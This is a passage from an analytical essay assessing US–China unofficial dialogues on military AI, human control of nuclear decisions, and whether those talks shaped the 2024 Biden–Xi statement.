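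The last of these addresses a fear that analysts at the National University of Defense Technology expressed in 2021, when they warned that AI could quickly paralyze nuclear systems. But it would still allow the United States to use AI to look for Chinese missiles. The rule for peacetime meetings might not cover the reef example, in which Chinese software recommends jamming an American drone, because the officers might not consider jamming a use of weapons.

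Sun's section is more detailed than his other writing about human control. He says others must be able to check that humans are in control, because in many systems the person only gives formal approval. He wants militaries to log AI errors and crisis channels to include technical ways of telling a real failure from a hostile act. He also argues that nuclear and conventional delivery systems often cannot be told apart, so governments should concentrate on judging what an activation means.

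For nuclear command, however, Sun accepts either a person "in the loop" or one "on the loop", who can only stop the machine. Read literally, this would allow a machine to act in nuclear command while an officer watches, which is weaker than the principle Xi and Biden endorsed. Sun may have meant tasks other than launching weapons, but he doesn't say so.

Xiao Qian describes the AI competition as a security dilemma, in which each country's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. She calls rebuilding basic trust the only workable way forward. She also wants each country to mark off the areas too sensitive for cooperation, and the two to cooperate on less sensitive ones, such as AI safety principles. Most of Kahl's ideas concern the sensitive areas, so Xiao's approach could postpone many of them.

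The article does not cover the hardest military questions, including Taiwan, missile defense, no first use and the use of AI to find nuclear forces. Sisson writes in her closing comment that the model is meant to help people prepare for a time when politics allows more.

### Cyberattacks, but little about hunting missiles

In 2021 the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies and the Carnegie Endowment published an unofficial joint report on how cyberattacks could affect Chinese and American nuclear command systems. It dealt more directly with China's fears for its deterrent. Jiang (2026) writes that the Track II participants called for attention to this danger, but that nothing the two governments agreed on included their points.

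CISS, which organized the talks with Americans, has also discussed unintended escalation with Europeans. In a June 2026 report, CISS said it held four rounds of these talks in 2024 and 2025 with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation organization. Participants discussed the risks of AI weapons and decision-support systems, and measures to keep conflicts from escalating. They had different priorities but agreed that the security risks were urgent.

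The published accounts of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue contain little about survivability. Wu is on the team, and the scenarios included autonomous systems in the deep ocean, so the experts may well have discussed missile submarines. Qi raises the danger to second-strike forces in the 2026 volume, but as his own analysis. No published summary quotes a Chinese participant telling the Americans that AI could expose China's mobile missiles. Chinese strategists express that fear much more clearly in Chinese journals, where they are not talking with Americans.

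### What such talks can and can't reveal

R. David Edelman, a former American official in the dialogue, accepts in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the participants decide nothing. He argues that the talks are still useful because governments have no time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies, and can deny any connection to an idea that fails. He thinks mutual interest keeps the talks going, because the two governments don't trust each other. Hass adds that progress is uneven, with sudden gains after rounds in which nothing seems to happen.

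A second objection, that Chinese participants repeat the official line, is partly right. Much of the Chinese glossary comes from government papers, and when the webinar turned to arms races, Lu said, as Beijing does, that China was restraining itself. But other remarks go beyond official statements. Xiao acknowledged that political tension had limited what the dialogue achieved, and Sun's complaint about symbolic human control could apply to the PLA as well as the Pentagon. These remarks are better evidence of what the speakers think, because the speakers gain less by making them.

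The third objection is that people who accept invitations tend to favor talks. Suppose 30 of 100 Chinese specialists favor talks with Americans and half of them would attend, while only one in ten of the others would. Fifteen supporters and seven others would come, so about two-thirds of the people in the room would favor talks, compared with 30 percent of all the specialists. The organizers' replies don't address this. The bias matters most for claims about what "Chinese experts" think, and much less for learning how a particular expert reasons.

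Another weakness of American accounts of the meetings is that they can include secondhand remarks by unnamed people. The anonymous American official in the DefenseScoop article remembered a Chinese official who proposed a "75% safety level". When the Americans asked whether a 25% risk of an accident was acceptable, he asked what harm that would do: "One dead American?" The American official thought he might have been joking. Because the remark is secondhand and may have been a joke, it is almost no evidence of Chinese safety standards, though people might easily repeat it as if it were.

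Shanahan said that he could be cynical about such talks too, but went into every meeting with his "eyes wide open". The signed Chinese texts are the safest evidence because they show what a scholar was willing to defend under his or her own name, and readers can compare them with what the same person writes in Chinese for Chinese readers.

### Whether the dialogue shaped the 2024 statement

The strongest claim for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is that it helped produce the statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons. Kahl told the webinar that the teams had agreed on the principle before the presidents endorsed it. Andrew Forrest, who founded the Minderoo Foundation and had paid for the work, went further and said that the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary". His explanation is weak because the first American glossary appeared only 11 weeks before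 the Lima meeting, had no entry on decisions to use nuclear weapons, and was not common to the two sides.

The timing supports Kahl's more modest claim. In April 2024, seven months before Lima, Brookings wrote that both teams believed humans must control "the final decision to use nuclear weapons". That wording is closer to the Lima statement than to the broader promise Britain, France and the United States made in 2022. Officials on both sides could have known the teams' view, because the two institutes sent summaries to their governments.

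However, the Chinese account published the same month doesn't mention the nuclear principle. CISS's interim report covers terms, scenarios and the risks of AI in general. Xiao and Zhu say only that experts on both sides stressed the role of humans in managing crises. CISS may have left the principle out because official talks were about to start. Still, before Lima, the claim that Chinese participants had agreed to the principle rested on an American summary.

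The United States had also made its own promise in 2022, so it didn't need the dialogue to think of the idea. China had supported human control of military AI in general since 2021. The dialogue could have shown American officials that Chinese experts would accept a narrow nuclear version, and shown Chinese officials that the wording was safe. The two governments could have learned the same things at their talks in Geneva in May 2024. Hass called those talks "shambolic" and said the two sides came with different expectations about the agenda, which the years of unofficial preparation evidently hadn't prevented.

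Participants in other dialogues make similar claims. The anonymous American in the Thailand group thought that without Track II, AI would probably not have been on the agenda when Biden and Xi met in November 2023. An article in China-US Focus credited the unofficial channels with laying an important foundation for official talks. Qi says Track II has had "tangible policy impact" but gives no example.

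Something similar may have happened in 2026. In February, Brookings and CISS discussed the misuse of AI by non-state actors in Munich, according to a CISS report published in March. In May, Bessent said that the official dialogue would aim to keep powerful models away from such actors. By then many people outside the Brookings-CISS dialogue had the same worry, so the timing is no stronger evidence of influence than that of the Lima statement.

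The 2021 report on cyberattacks came from the same kind of people but, by Jiang's account, didn't show up in official agreements. Following its advice could have meant giving up some cyber operations, whereas keeping humans in charge of nuclear launches didn't require either government to give up anything it wanted to do. If the dialogue did influence the Lima statement, it probably succeeded partly for that reason, and limiting the hunt for missile submarines would mean giving up much more. An official who helped draft the statement could say where its wording came from, but the organizers don't quote one in their accounts.
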